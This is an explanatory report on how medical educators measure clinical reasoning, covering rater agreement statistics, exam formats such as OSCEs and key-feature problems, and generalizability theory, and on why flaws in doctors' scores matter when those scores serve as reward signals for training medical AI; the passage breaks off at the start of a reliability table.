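# Assessing clinical reasoning and using the assessments as reward signals for medical AI

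## What is clinical reasoning, and why do good doctors disagree about it?

Clinical reasoning is the thinking by which a clinician gathers information, forms and revises diagnoses, and chooses what to do. Medical schools and licensing bodies try to assess it before they let anyone practise alone, but this has been difficult for decades because competent doctors often disagree about the same patient. Developers of medical AI now face the same problem. They ask doctors to judge what a language model has written about a patient, turn the judgements into scores, and use the scores to compare models and train new ones, so any faults in the scores affect the training.

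Working mostly separately, medical educators have learned a good deal about how human grading goes wrong, and machine-learning researchers have studied what happens when a computer system is trained hard to maximize a score. Both fields first have to decide what the score should measure.

### What the term covers

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. The doctor asks about recent operations, past clots and cancer, and examines her heart, lungs and legs. The doctor uses this information to draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The list would include pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the arteries of the lung.

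The choice of tests depends on the ranking. The current American *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scan if the chance of an embolism is above 50%. Below that, a blood test called D-dimer can come first, and a low enough result makes the scan unnecessary. The next part is management, which means deciding whether to treat, with what, in hospital or at home, and what to tell the patient. In practice the parts overlap, because a surprising test result sends the doctor back to the patient with new questions.

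Researchers have not agreed on one definition of clinical reasoning. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* (Gordon, Rencic and colleagues, 2022) describes a literature review that found 110 terms for clinical reasoning or closely related ideas. Some of these terms mean different things in different fields. In one area of surgery, "judgement" means respect for tissue, and assessors measure it by the force a trainee applies. In nursing, it tends to mean the decision at the end of the reasoning. Gordon and colleagues ask researchers to state which definition they use and whether they are assessing reasoning as a process (the steps) or as an outcome (the answer), but do not ask everyone to adopt the same definition. Their own broad description includes the patient's circumstances and preferences, so the reasoning behind a decision is incomplete if it ignores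 what the patient wants, even if the science is good.

A correct diagnosis can come from a guess, or from scans that the patient did not need. According to Creager and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the patients whom doctors investigate for pulmonary embolism turn out to have one, so a doctor who declared all of them free of clots without examining anybody would be right more than nine times in ten. A doctor can also reason well and still be wrong. Clinicians accept a diagnostic strategy for embolism if it misses no more than 2% of cases among the people it clears. At that limit, a doctor who follows every step correctly will still wrongly reassure one in fifty of the patients they clear. Examiners cannot observe the reasoning itself, so they have to infer it from what the doctor asks, writes and does.

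### How a model learns from a mark

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of existing text. This makes it fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to give careful answers rather than careless ones, because the text contains both.

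A later stage of training, reinforcement learning, supplies the tendency. The developer has the model produce several answers to a question, and each answer receives a score, the reward signal. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose four answers to a clinical question score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. In one common scheme, the first answer becomes more likely and the last becomes less likely, while the middle two have no effect because they match the average of 0.6. Over many thousands of questions, the procedure searches for the parameters that maximize the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over questions x and the model's answers y. The procedure receives only the score, not the reason for it, so a deduction for a dangerous dose has the same effect as an equal deduction for an answer that was too short.

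The results of training therefore depend on how the reward is calculated. In arithmetic, a program can compare the answer with the known one, and in software it can run tests on the code. Some medical answers can be checked this way too, such as answers to multiple-choice questions and drug doses calculated from body weight. Most clinical questions have no answer key, so developers rely on doctors' judgment. They either have doctors write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another language model applies to each answer, or train a separate reward model to predict which answers doctors would prefer.

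A patient's outcome is a weak check on any single medical decision. Craciun, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome*, discuss a study in which doctors withheld treatment from 266 patients with very small lung clots and no clot in the large veins of the legs. Within 90 days, 3.1% had a new clot. The other 97% or so would look like successes whether or not withholding treatment was the best choice for them, and no one can see what would have happened to the same patients if they had been treated. Outcomes can separate good policies from bad ones in a trial with thousands of patients, but they come too late and depend too much on chance to be used to grade a single answer.

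That leaves the judgement of doctors, and we first need to find out whether another doctor would make the same judgement.

### Reliability, validity and two ways of counting agreement

Reliability is the extent to which a score would be reproduced with other examiners, other cases or on another occasion. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. This definition is more demanding than everyday usage, which treats validity as a property of the test itself. Gordon and colleagues often met that assumption in their review and regard it as a mistake. For instance, evidence that an examination can tell which students should pass a paediatrics course does not justify using it to decide which paediatricians may practise independently, even if the questions are identical, because the decision and the population are different.

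They also treat reliability as only one part of the evidence for validity. A scorer that marked clinical answers by counting their words would be perfectly reliable but useless as a measure of clinical reasoning.

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but it can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, two doctors might assess the same 100 patients for a suspected lung clot and each decide that 10 have one.

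| | Doctor B: clot | Doctor B: no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: clot | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Doctor A: no clot | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose two doctors each diagnose a clot in 10 of the same 100 patients. They agree on 84 patients overall, but on only two of the 18 whom at least one doctor thought had a clot. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If each doctor assigned the 10 "clot" labels at random, both would say "clot" for 1% of patients (0.1 × 0.1) and "no clot" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that could have been achieved beyond chance, which here is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each doctor had instead labeled half the patients "clot" and they had still agreed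 on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

For scores on a scale, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which gives the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things under assessment. Suppose several doctors score a batch of answers out of ten. Differences between the answers contribute a variance of 4, differences in how strict the doctors are contribute 1, and everything else, such as a doctor's quirky reaction to one answer, contributes 3. The ICC is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 3), or 0.5. Half of the variation in the marks is about the answers. (Educational researchers have worked out in detail how to divide up the other half.)

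Neither statistic can show who is right. Two doctors who share the same misconception will have an excellent kappa.

### How often doctors differ about patients

Disagreement should be rare in pathology, because the evidence on a glass slide doesn't change and every reader sees the same thing. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 115 practising pathologists in eight American states. Each read 60 cases from a collection of 240 breast biopsies, one slide per case, and placed each biopsy in one of four categories: benign; atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts; or invasive cancer.

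Overall, 75.3% of the 6,900 readings matched the reference diagnosis, but agreement was 96% for invasive cancer and only 48% for atypia. When pathologists disagreed with a reference diagnosis of atypia, they more often chose a milder category than a more severe one.

The reference diagnoses also came from pathologists. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, a later paper from the same research programme, reports that three experienced pathologists read every case independently, then held several meetings to agree on a diagnosis. Before they conferred, they had been unanimous in only 75% of cases. The 48% therefore measures agreement with a small expert committee, not accuracy against some fact about the tissue.

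Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-read biopsies they had diagnosed some months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis in 92% of cases of invasive cancer, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. The last figure is close to the 48%, though the two are not directly comparable. If pathologists match their own earlier opinion only about half the time, much of the dispute about atypia seems to come from borderline slides and an unsteady boundary between categories, rather than from rival schools of thought.

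These numbers overstate the disagreement in everyday practice, because Elmore and colleagues chose many difficult cases and their readers could not ask a colleague or order another stain. In a routine second review of 4,950 breast biopsies, cited in the same paper on imaging, reviewers differed from the original report in 403 cases, about 8%. But difficult cases are the most useful ones for building a test or a reward signal, since easy cases do not distinguish one good answer from another.

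Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, it ran field trials at academic hospitals in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, four hours to two weeks apart, without knowing each other's diagnosis. Seemüller, in the collection *DSM-5*, gives the kappas for several conditions. The highest was 0.78, for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.50 for schizoaffective disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reported a kappa of 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in the manual.

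Seemüller calls even 0.40 good, and the reliability for depression very disappointing. These labels are conventions, and on another widely used scale 0.40 is only fair. Kappa also depends on how common a diagnosis is in the sample, so comparisons between the conditions need some care. Still, these were trained clinicians with the criteria in front of them. Unlike the pathologists, they saw slightly different evidence, because a patient may tell the second interviewer something the first never heard, or may feel better by then.

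### Four causes of disagreement

A percentage or a kappa combines disagreements that have little in common. At least four causes of disagreement matter for marking, and we can tell them apart by asking what would resolve each one.

Doctors sometimes disagree because one of them has made an error. Creager and colleagues warn that the newer blood-thinning tablets, the direct oral anticoagulants, may cause miscarriage or fetal abnormalities. A doctor who forgets this might prescribe one to a pregnant woman with a lung clot, while colleagues choose an injection. The doctor will withdraw the prescription once someone points out the mistake, and an examiner should mark down the original choice.

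In other cases, doctors disagree because they lack a piece of information and make different assumptions about it. This must explain some of the disagreement in the DSM-5 trials and in Elmore's study, where a second slide might have settled the matter. Written test cases have many such gaps. If a case leaves out the patient's kidney function, one doctor will assume that it is normal and another will assume, given her age, that it is not. They seem to disagree about treatment, but they are in effect treating different patients, and their answers would converge if the case included the missing result.

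Disagreements that come from thin evidence are harder to resolve. The doctors know the same facts about the patient and make no mistakes, but the research does not settle which choice is better, and each doctor relies on a different part of it. Only further research would end the disagreement, and until then no one can fault either doctor for ignorance.

Finally, doctors and patients weigh risks differently. In an invented example, a treatment prevents 2.5 clots and causes 2 major bleeds per 100 patients over three months. Someone who considers a clot and a bleed equally bad should choose treatment, but someone who considers a bleed one and a half times as bad should decline, because the 2 bleeds then count as much as 3 clots. They agree on the treatment's effects, so no trial, however large, would resolve their disagreement. In a real consultation, the patient's weighting should decide,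 though patients often ask what the doctor would do. Written test cases seldom record what the patient fears most, so the doctor's weighting tends to influence the answer.

Only the last two causes produce fully legitimate disagreement, in which doctors give different answers to the same case and each answer is defensible on the evidence and within accepted practice. An error is not defensible, and doctors who fill a gap with different assumptions are not answering the same case.

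Someone marking a divergent answer often cannot tell from the answer alone why it diverges. Physician raters, the doctors who score the output of AI models, also disagree with one another, and a score alone does not show which of the four causes was responsible. Real disagreements often have more than one cause, as one case shows.

### A small clot and an old bleed

A 78-year-old woman goes to hospital with a sharp pain on breathing in. Her pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level are normal. A CT scan shows one small gap in the flow of dye through a subsegmental artery, several branchings out from the main artery of the lung. The radiologist reports a pulmonary embolism. An ultrasound of both legs finds no clot. She has no cancer, and her heart and lungs are otherwise healthy. Five years ago she needed a transfusion for a bleeding stomach ulcer, which has since healed. Should she take an anticoagulant,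 a drug that stops clots from forming or growing, for at least three months?

Cases like hers are not rare. Subsegmental clots make up roughly 3% to 12% of the embolisms found on CT scans, according to *Prevalence of and Eligibility for Surveillance Without Anticoagulation Among Adults* (2023), and that share has grown as scanners have improved.

In the American guideline, Creager and colleagues give their strongest class of recommendation to anticoagulation for acute pulmonary embolism unless the patient has an absolute contraindication. An ulcer that healed years ago would not normally count as one. The randomised evidence for this rule is only a 1960 trial of 35 patients, in which five died without anticoagulants and none died with them. Later observational studies also support anticoagulation. But doctors in 1960 had no CT scanners, so the trial cannot have included patients diagnosed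 with clots so small that only CT can detect them.

The guideline allows for this. It sorts patients by severity into categories A to E, and this woman would fall into B1, the category for patients with symptoms, a low risk score and only subsegmental clots. The guideline separates this group from patients with larger clots partly because the decision to anticoagulate may differ, depending on where the clot is and whether there is another in the legs, but it gives no rule for making that decision.

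Craciun and colleagues consider monitoring without anticoagulants defensible only if the patient has a single defect confirmed by an expert reader, no clot in the large veins of either leg, good heart and lung reserves, no cancer or other lasting risk factor, and reliable follow-up. *Personalized anticoagulant therapy in venous thromboembolism* (2026) allows monitoring alone for selected low-risk patients whose risk of bleeding is high, and describes the question as one of the most debated in the field. With monitoring, the patient would get careful instructions about when to seek urgent help, close follow-up, and a second leg ultrasound after a week.

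The study of 266 untreated patients clarified the disagreement somewhat but did not settle it. The researchers found a 3.1% rate of new clots, which was higher than they had expected. According to Medicom, a publisher of conference reports, they concluded that their results favour anticoagulation, whereas the guideline of the American College of Chest Physicians suggested monitoring for low-risk patients. The researchers also thought the risk might differ with age and between single and multiple clots. This patient is older, which may raise her risk, and has a single clot, which may lower it. The study had no treated group, so it could not show how many of the new clots an anticoagulant would have prevented or how many bleeds it would have caused.

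She also may not have a clot at all. McKenna, who reported on the same study for doctors, notes that people who read scans often disagree about defects this small. The summary of one trial in TrialX's *Clinical surveillance vs anticoagulation* lists the possible explanations: a true embolism, a more benign form of one, the lungs' normal clearing of small clots, or an artefact of the scan.

That trial should eventually reduce the disagreement. *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation For low-risk patiEnts with isolated SubSegmental Pulmonary Embolism* (Baumgartner, Klok and colleagues, 2020) describes its protocol, in which low-risk patients receive either an anticoagulant or a placebo. The European trial listing CTIS shows it still recruiting in 2026, with 276 participants planned. A larger British trial, described in Veeva's *Stopping anticoagulation for isolated or incidental subsegmental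 pulmonary embolism*, has a target of 1,466 participants.

Suppose a panel of ten doctors considers this case. The panel is invented, like the patient, and its votes don't come from a survey. Six would anticoagulate, citing the general rule and the unexpectedly high rate of new clots, and they consider a healed ulcer a manageable risk. Three would monitor her with repeat leg ultrasound, because she meets nearly all the published conditions and they give more weight to the risk of another bleed in a woman of 78. One would repeat the imaging before deciding, because the finding could be an artefact, which would not justify an anticoagulant.

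The six doctors and the three disagree legitimately, both because the evidence is thin and because they weigh the considerations differently. A larger panel would not resolve the disagreement. The tenth doctor voted differently partly because information was missing. If a clearer scan confirmed the clot, that doctor would still have to side with the six or the three.

None of the ten would give her a clot-dissolving drug. Such drugs can save the life of a patient whose circulation is failing, but they can also cause serious bleeding, sometimes in the brain. Craciun and colleagues report that, for stable, low-risk patients, the European and American guidelines both advise against these drugs, and the American one classes them as harmful. A doctor who proposed one here would be making an error, even though the panel split 6–3–1 over everything else.

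## How do medical schools and licensing bodies test clinical reasoning?

No single test covers everything a doctor does between meeting a patient and choosing a treatment, so medical schools and licensing bodies combine several. *Clinical reasoning assessment methods* (Daniel, Rencic, Durning and colleagues, 2019) reviews 377 articles about tests for medical students and doctors, and sorts the tests into 19 established methods and a group of experimental ones. It splits reasoning into seven components and rates how well each method assesses each component, from 0 (not addressed) to 2 (a primary focus). The table gives the average ratings for eight methods on four of the components.

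| Method | What the candidate does | Gathering information | Leading diagnosis | Justifying the diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Picks the best answer about a written case | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Patient management problems | Works through a long simulated case, choosing actions from lists | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Key-feature problems | Makes the two or three critical decisions in a short case | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
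| Oral examination | Answers an examiner's questions about a case | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| OSCE | Performs tasks at a circuit of timed stations | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Direct observation, such as the mini-CEX | Sees a real patient while an examiner watches | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Chart-stimulated recall | Explains decisions recorded in a real patient's notes | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Written notes | Writes up a real or simulated patient | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

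The ratings are the reviewers' own opinions, so small differences mean little, but some of the gaps are wide. Multiple-choice questions score very well for assessing the leading diagnosis but zero for assessing justification, because candidates pick an answer without explaining it. The reviewers rated none of the 19 methods "very good" on all seven components.

Bedside tests assess more of the reasoning than written tests do, but they can include only a few patients, while written tests can include dozens of cases. The number of cases matters because performance on one clinical case poorly predicts performance on the next, which is called case specificity. Daniel and colleagues therefore recommend using a mixture of both.

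### Multiple-choice questions and patient management problems

A multiple-choice question describes a patient and asks for the best of up to five answers. Once the question writers have agreed on the answer key, a computer can mark the responses without any examiner's judgment. High-stakes multiple-choice examinations last six to eight hours and typically have a reliability above 0.85, where 1 means perfectly reproducible scores.

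The main complaint about standard multiple-choice questions is cueing, where a candidate who would never have thought of pulmonary embolism may recognise it in a list of five diagnoses. Extended-matching questions, which use one list of usually eight or more options for several cases, seem to reduce the problem. But both formats supply the history and test results, so the candidate never has to decide what to ask.

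Patient management problems, which appeared in the 1960s, attempted to test that decision. The candidate read a patient's opening complaint, then chose questions, examinations and tests from long lists. Each choice revealed a result, and some changed the course of the case. A panel of experts had weighted every option beforehand, and the candidate earned points for choosing useful actions and avoiding harmful ones.

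The test looked far more like medical practice than a multiple-choice paper did, but final-year students and doctors in their first two years after graduation generally scored higher on it than practising physicians.

Research on expertise suggested that practising doctors scored lower because they needed less information than novices to reach the right answer, not because they had become careless. With experience, doctors build up what psychologists call illness scripts, organised memories of how a disease usually presents and in whom. These let them recognise a familiar problem from a few details. When a test awards points for each useful action, they therefore miss points for every question they didn't need to ask.

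Suppose, in an invented case, that a panel lists 20 useful actions worth one point each, and that only three of them really determine what happens to the patient. An experienced doctor takes nine actions, including all three critical ones, and scores 9 out of 20. A student works down the list and takes 18, but misses one of the critical three. The student scores 18. Nothing is wrong with any single point on the panel's list, because each of the 20 actions is useful. The fault comes from adding them up as though they were interchangeable. (Many of the rubrics that developers now apply to AI answers also add up points for separate items.)

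Negative points for harmful actions did not solve this, because most unnecessary questions do no harm and only take time, which paper simulations did not penalize.

The experts who set the weights also disagreed considerably about how many points an action deserved and about the best route through the case. Scores on different cases correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2, so an examination needed many cases to give a candidate a stable score, but each case took a long time to complete.

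Patient management problems were dropped as a high-stakes test after comparisons with multiple-choice questions, the format they were supposed to improve on, showed that their extra realism added hours of work but very little information about the candidate. Daniel and colleagues cite studies from 1975 and 1984 in which scores on the two formats correlated highly, even on items meant to test clinical judgement, and multiple-choice questions were more reliable for the same testing time.

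### Key-feature problems

Key-feature problems test a candidate's decisions without simulating the whole case. A key feature is a critical step in resolving a particular clinical problem. Experts agree on two or three for each case, and candidates get marks only for those. The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the country's qualifying examination for doctors, developed the approach. Australian licensing examinations also use it.

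Daniel and colleagues give the example of a 48-year-old man who comes to an emergency department with a sudden headache, the worst of his life. He has had migraines before, but this feels different. The candidate first lists up to three diagnoses, then chooses up to seven further items of history and examination from a list of 24. A good candidate will include subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), ask about its risk factors, and examine the nervous system. Asking about nasal congestion earns nothing and uses up one of the seven choices.

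In the invented case with three critical actions, the experienced doctor would now score 3 out of 3 and the student 2 out of 3, which reverses their ranking.

Most key-feature examinations do not deduct points for wrong answers. The writers can penalise a dangerous action or excessive testing only if they decide in advance that avoiding it is a key feature of the case, so a harmful choice that nobody foresaw carries no penalty.

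Because the cases are short, an exam can include more of them, although a high-stakes exam still needs more than 40 cases and about four hours to reach a reliability of 0.8. The evidence for validity is better than for most methods, since two large studies found that scores correlate with how doctors later perform in practice. The hard work comes earlier, when experts meet to agree on which decisions matter. If they choose badly, the exam will be consistently wrong. The method also captures little of how a candidate reached a decision, hence its rating of 0.6 for justification.

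### The long case, the oral examination and the OSCE

Before any of these written formats, examiners usually assessed how candidates think by questioning them in person. In the traditional long case, a candidate takes a history from one patient, examines them, and presents the findings to examiners, who ask questions. Other oral examinations start from a written case. An examiner can ask why the candidate ruled out a diagnosis, or what they would do if the scan were normal, and can keep asking until the candidate has no more answers, which no written test of the period allowed.

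A long case tests a candidate on only one patient, which is a very small sample. Daniel and colleagues describe an analysis in which the candidate's ability explained only a moderate share of the variation in marks, and the choice of case explained almost as much. To get reliability above 0.7, a school would need four long cases with two examiners at each. Structured oral examinations can be reliable with about ten half-hour cases, or five hours per candidate. Even then, examiners may end up testing recall, and research has found that a candidate's clothing can affect the mark. Candidates who appeal may also have no written record of their answers.

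The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) tests candidates on more patients in the same amount of time. Candidates move around a circuit of short stations with tasks such as taking a history from an actor who plays a patient or interpreting a heart tracing. Every candidate gets the same problems. In Canada's licensing examination, scores from 10 to 14 stations over three to four hours were highly reliable.

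The OSCE also shows whether a candidate asks the right questions, so it has the highest rating in the table for gathering information. But people behave differently when watched, so the scores probably reflect a candidate's best performance. Daniel and colleagues found no meaningful data on whether the scores predict later clinical reasoning.

### Checklists against global ratings

The examiner at each station usually has a checklist, a global rating scale, or both. A checklist divides the task into items, traditionally marked "done" or "not done". On a global rating scale, the examiner judges the whole performance, for instance from "fail" to "excellent". Checklists add up points for actions, much as patient management problems did, although they had seemed likely to make scoring objective.

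*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), 14 family-practice residents (doctors still in training) and 14 experienced family physicians. Each participant interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients, for 15 minutes each, and an examiner scored every interview with a done-or-not-done checklist and a global rating. The experienced physicians got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

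The participants also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end. All three groups became more accurate during the interview, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The result is harder to interpret than the paper's title suggests, because the two scores led to opposite conclusions and accuracy did not clearly support either. The physicians may have interviewed more skilfully in ways that the diagnosis didn't show, or the examiners may have responded partly to the manner of an experienced colleague.

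*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) looked for what the checklist had missed by coding every utterance in videotapes of interviews with the same design. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the experienced physicians said. The rest of what the physicians said included empathic comments, information and summaries, none of which a checklist of questions would credit. Yet only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the other patterns were too subtle to count. So adding an item for each thing that experts do would not fix the checklist.

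The 1999 result was largely treated as settled, although it came from 42 people at two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh (2019) re-examined the question using 27 stations from three OSCEs for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. At just one station, global ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not, while at 13 stations both rose equally.

This is good evidence that checklists can detect progress during training, but weaker evidence against the original finding, because the people who scored lower on the checklist in 1999 were fully trained physicians and Wood and Pugh studied only residents. The results could both be right if residents' scores rise as they learn to ask the necessary questions, then fall years later as they learn which ones to skip.

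Agreement between examiners doesn't show whether checklists or global ratings are better either. A systematic review of 45 studies of simulated tasks found almost the same agreement for checklists (0.81) as for global ratings (0.78), and the two kinds of score correlated at 0.76. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to another (0.80 against 0.69). But about half of the studies were about surgery, and most of the others covered endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia, where much of the skill is doing the steps in the right order. The results are weaker evidence about how to score a conversation with a patient whose diagnosis is unclear.

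A generic global rating scale is convenient because it can be used at every station, but *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a thesis from the University of Ottawa, warns that such scales may represent clinical expertise too narrowly. They also depend more on the examiner's personal judgment. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* examined a compromise, in which examiners rate several broad areas of performance, and concluded that there was no best way to run an OSCE.

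Some schools have instead changed the checklist. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* points out that a candidate can miss something essential and still collect enough marks to pass the station. One remedy, borrowed from key-feature problems, is to use fewer items, group small actions into larger ones, and give more marks to the most important items.

Homer, Fuller, Hallam and colleagues (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, measured the effect of weighting checklist items in a final-year examination at Leeds with 13 stations, typically with 13 items each. An item might give 0, 1 or 4 points for "not done", "done" and "done well". The examiners saw only letters on the scoring sheet, not points, so the researchers could rescore the examination with simpler weights and be fairly sure that the examiners would have made the same choices.

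Switching to the simple weights changed the result for eight candidates, or 3%. Five who had failed under the real weights would have passed, and three who had passed would have failed. Homer and colleagues estimate that this is about 30% of borderline candidates, assuming that roughly a tenth of the class is borderline. The real weights also gave slightly better reliability and a closer match between checklist scores and global grades. The study shows that weights matter near the pass mark, but not that the real weights were the right ones, because no one checked which of the eight would make safe doctors.

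Doctors who write checklists often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count, according to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*. They disagree especially about physical examination, because habits differ between specialties and training hospitals.

### Observation at work and written notes

Unlike the examinations described so far, the mini-CEX (mini clinical evaluation exercise) takes place during ordinary work. An examiner watches a trainee with a real patient and rates several skills, including clinical judgement. It takes little preparation, but about 12 to 14 observations are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8. Some examiners compare the trainee with other trainees, and others with how they would have handled the patient themselves. Few seem to use fixed criteria.

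In chart-stimulated recall, an examiner reads the trainee's notes after the patient has left, then asks about the thinking behind them for 25 to 35 minutes per patient, including feedback. This method assesses justification very well and can uncover good reasons that the trainee never wrote down. However, the trainee may also give reasons they only thought of later. Daniel and colleagues report that no one knows how many encounters a high-stakes decision would require.

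Examiners can also score just the notes, which is the closest of these methods to grading text from a language model. The IDEA tool assesses students' hospital admission notes and is named for what a good note should contain: an interpretive summary, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the reasoning, and alternatives. R-IDEA, a revision for residents' and fellows' notes, gives up to ten points across these elements. Researchers have since used R-IDEA to score notes written by language models.

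Agreement between examiners on written notes is generally only fair to moderate. Examiners differ in how strict they are, which facts they consider relevant, and whether they prefer a complete note or a concise one.

A detailed rubric can make it easier for people who are not doctors to do the scoring. In research on short written answers, their scores correlated at 0.87 with physicians' scores when they had a specific rubric to follow. This suggests that much of the medical judgement goes into writing the rubric, and that anyone who applies it faithfully will reproduce both the insights and the mistakes in it.

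The Assessment of Reasoning Tool does a similar job for spoken case presentations. It comes from the US-based Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine and covers five areas: purposeful information gathering, a concise statement of the problem, a ranked differential diagnosis, sensible testing, and reflection on one's own thinking. The developers had planned a sixth, on choosing the right illness script, but dropped it because a teacher cannot identify that step by listening. They meant the tool for feedback, not pass-or-fail decisions, and piloted it with only ten teachers.

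### When several answers are defensible

The case of the 78-year-old woman with the tiny lung clot would be hard to use in most of these tests. Six members of the invented panel chose an anticoagulant, three chose monitoring and one chose repeat imaging.

Writers of multiple-choice questions would normally leave her out because the format needs one best answer, or they could change her case until it had one. If she had active cancer, for example, she would no longer meet the published conditions for monitoring, and "start an anticoagulant" could safely be marked correct. Either way, the exam would no longer test the contested decision. An exam made entirely of such questions can have excellent reliability without measuring how a doctor copes when the evidence is insufficient.

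A patient management problem would keep her case in the exam, but its panel would have to agree on a preferred approach. If the six members who didn't favor monitoring outvoted the others, a candidate who chose monitoring would lose points for a legitimate disagreement.

In a key features question, the writers can accept more than one answer. They might give full marks for either an anticoagulant or monitoring with repeat leg ultrasound, and make avoiding clot-dissolving drugs a separate key feature, since all ten doctors agree on it. This is fair to both views and catches the dangerous error. But a candidate who chooses monitoring after weighing her old ulcer against the risk of a new clot gets the same mark as one who guesses it. The script concordance test instead gives partial credit according to how many experts on a panel chose each answer.

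An OSCE checklist can give marks for how the candidate discusses the treatment options, regardless of which one they choose. For example, it can credit a candidate for explaining both options and asking the woman whether she fears a clot or another bleed more. A rubric for written notes can similarly give marks for the explanation.

In an oral examination, chart-stimulated recall or a mini-CEX, the examiner judges the candidate's reasoning. A good examiner can ask a candidate who chose monitoring over an anticoagulant what finding would change the plan, and learn more from the reply than from the choice. But the examiner also has an opinion about the patient, and one who would have given the anticoagulant may find the same reply less convincing.

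## How much does a result depend on the examiner and the case?

A candidate's result depends partly on luck with examiners and patients. Finn, Cantillon and Flaherty (2014), in *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors*, showed 12 examiners the same videos of six first-year medical students at five stations, each worth 40 marks. At the hand-washing station, each examiner's median mark across the six students fell between 16 and 38. The examiner with the median of 16 gave similarly low marks at every station and may have read the scale differently, but the other 11 medians still ranged from 22 to 38. None of the 12 examiners had been trained for the task, which may have widened the gap.

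Differences like these can decide who passes. Finn and colleagues cite a 1974 study of the British physicians' membership examination, in which examiners worked in pairs. Candidates who met one particular examiner had a pass rate of 46%, compared with 66% for the other candidates.

A candidate's result depends much less on one harsh examiner, and less on one unlucky case, when there are 18 of each. Educational researchers use generalizability theory to work out how many examiners and cases are enough.

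### Splitting up the variation

The American psychologist Lee Cronbach developed generalizability theory, which divides up the variation that the intraclass correlation treats as error. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016) explain the steps in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*.

The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. In a licensing examination it is the candidate, and in a study of medical AI it could be a model or a single answer. The analyst then lists the facets, which are the conditions that could vary without changing what the examination is meant to measure. These are usually cases, examiners and occasions. A candidate who deserves to pass on Tuesday should also pass on Thursday with different patients and examiners.

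The next step is to estimate how much each source adds to the variance of the scores. Suppose many candidates take the same set of cases and two examiners watch every performance. If one candidate beats another on case after case, the gap between them counts as person variance. If she does better than the other candidate on the chest pain case but worse on the headache case, that counts as person-by-case variance. If the two examiners disagree about who did better across the cases, that counts as person-by-examiner variance. Whatever is left over is the residual. A statistical model estimates all of these amounts, called variance components, at once from the full table of scores.

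Some cases are also harder than others, and some examiners consistently score lower than their colleagues. If all candidates meet the same cases and examiners, these differences raise or lower everyone's score equally and do not affect the ranking.

Many examinations do not produce the data needed to separate all the sources of variation in scores. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues analysed an 18-station OSCE in Mexico City with one examiner at each station, so they had to treat the station, the examiner and the actor playing the patient as a single source. With data like theirs, one cannot tell a harsh examiner from a difficult station.

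### More cases or more examiners?

Once the analyst has the components, they can predict the reliability of an examination that no one has run yet. Researchers call the first step a generalizability study, or G study, and the second a decision study, or D study. For an examination in which each case has its own examiners, the formula is:

reliability = P ÷ [P + PC/n + R/(n × m)]

P is the person variance, PC is the person-by-case variance, and R combines the person-by-examiner variance with the residual. The number of cases is n and the number of examiners per case is m. The error from PC shrinks only when the candidate takes more cases, while the error from R shrinks with every extra rating.

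Suppose P is 0.10, PC is 0.40 and R is 0.50. These values are invented, but real examinations often have a similarly small person variance.

| Cases | Examiners per case | Ratings per candidate | PC/n | R/(n × m) | Reliability |
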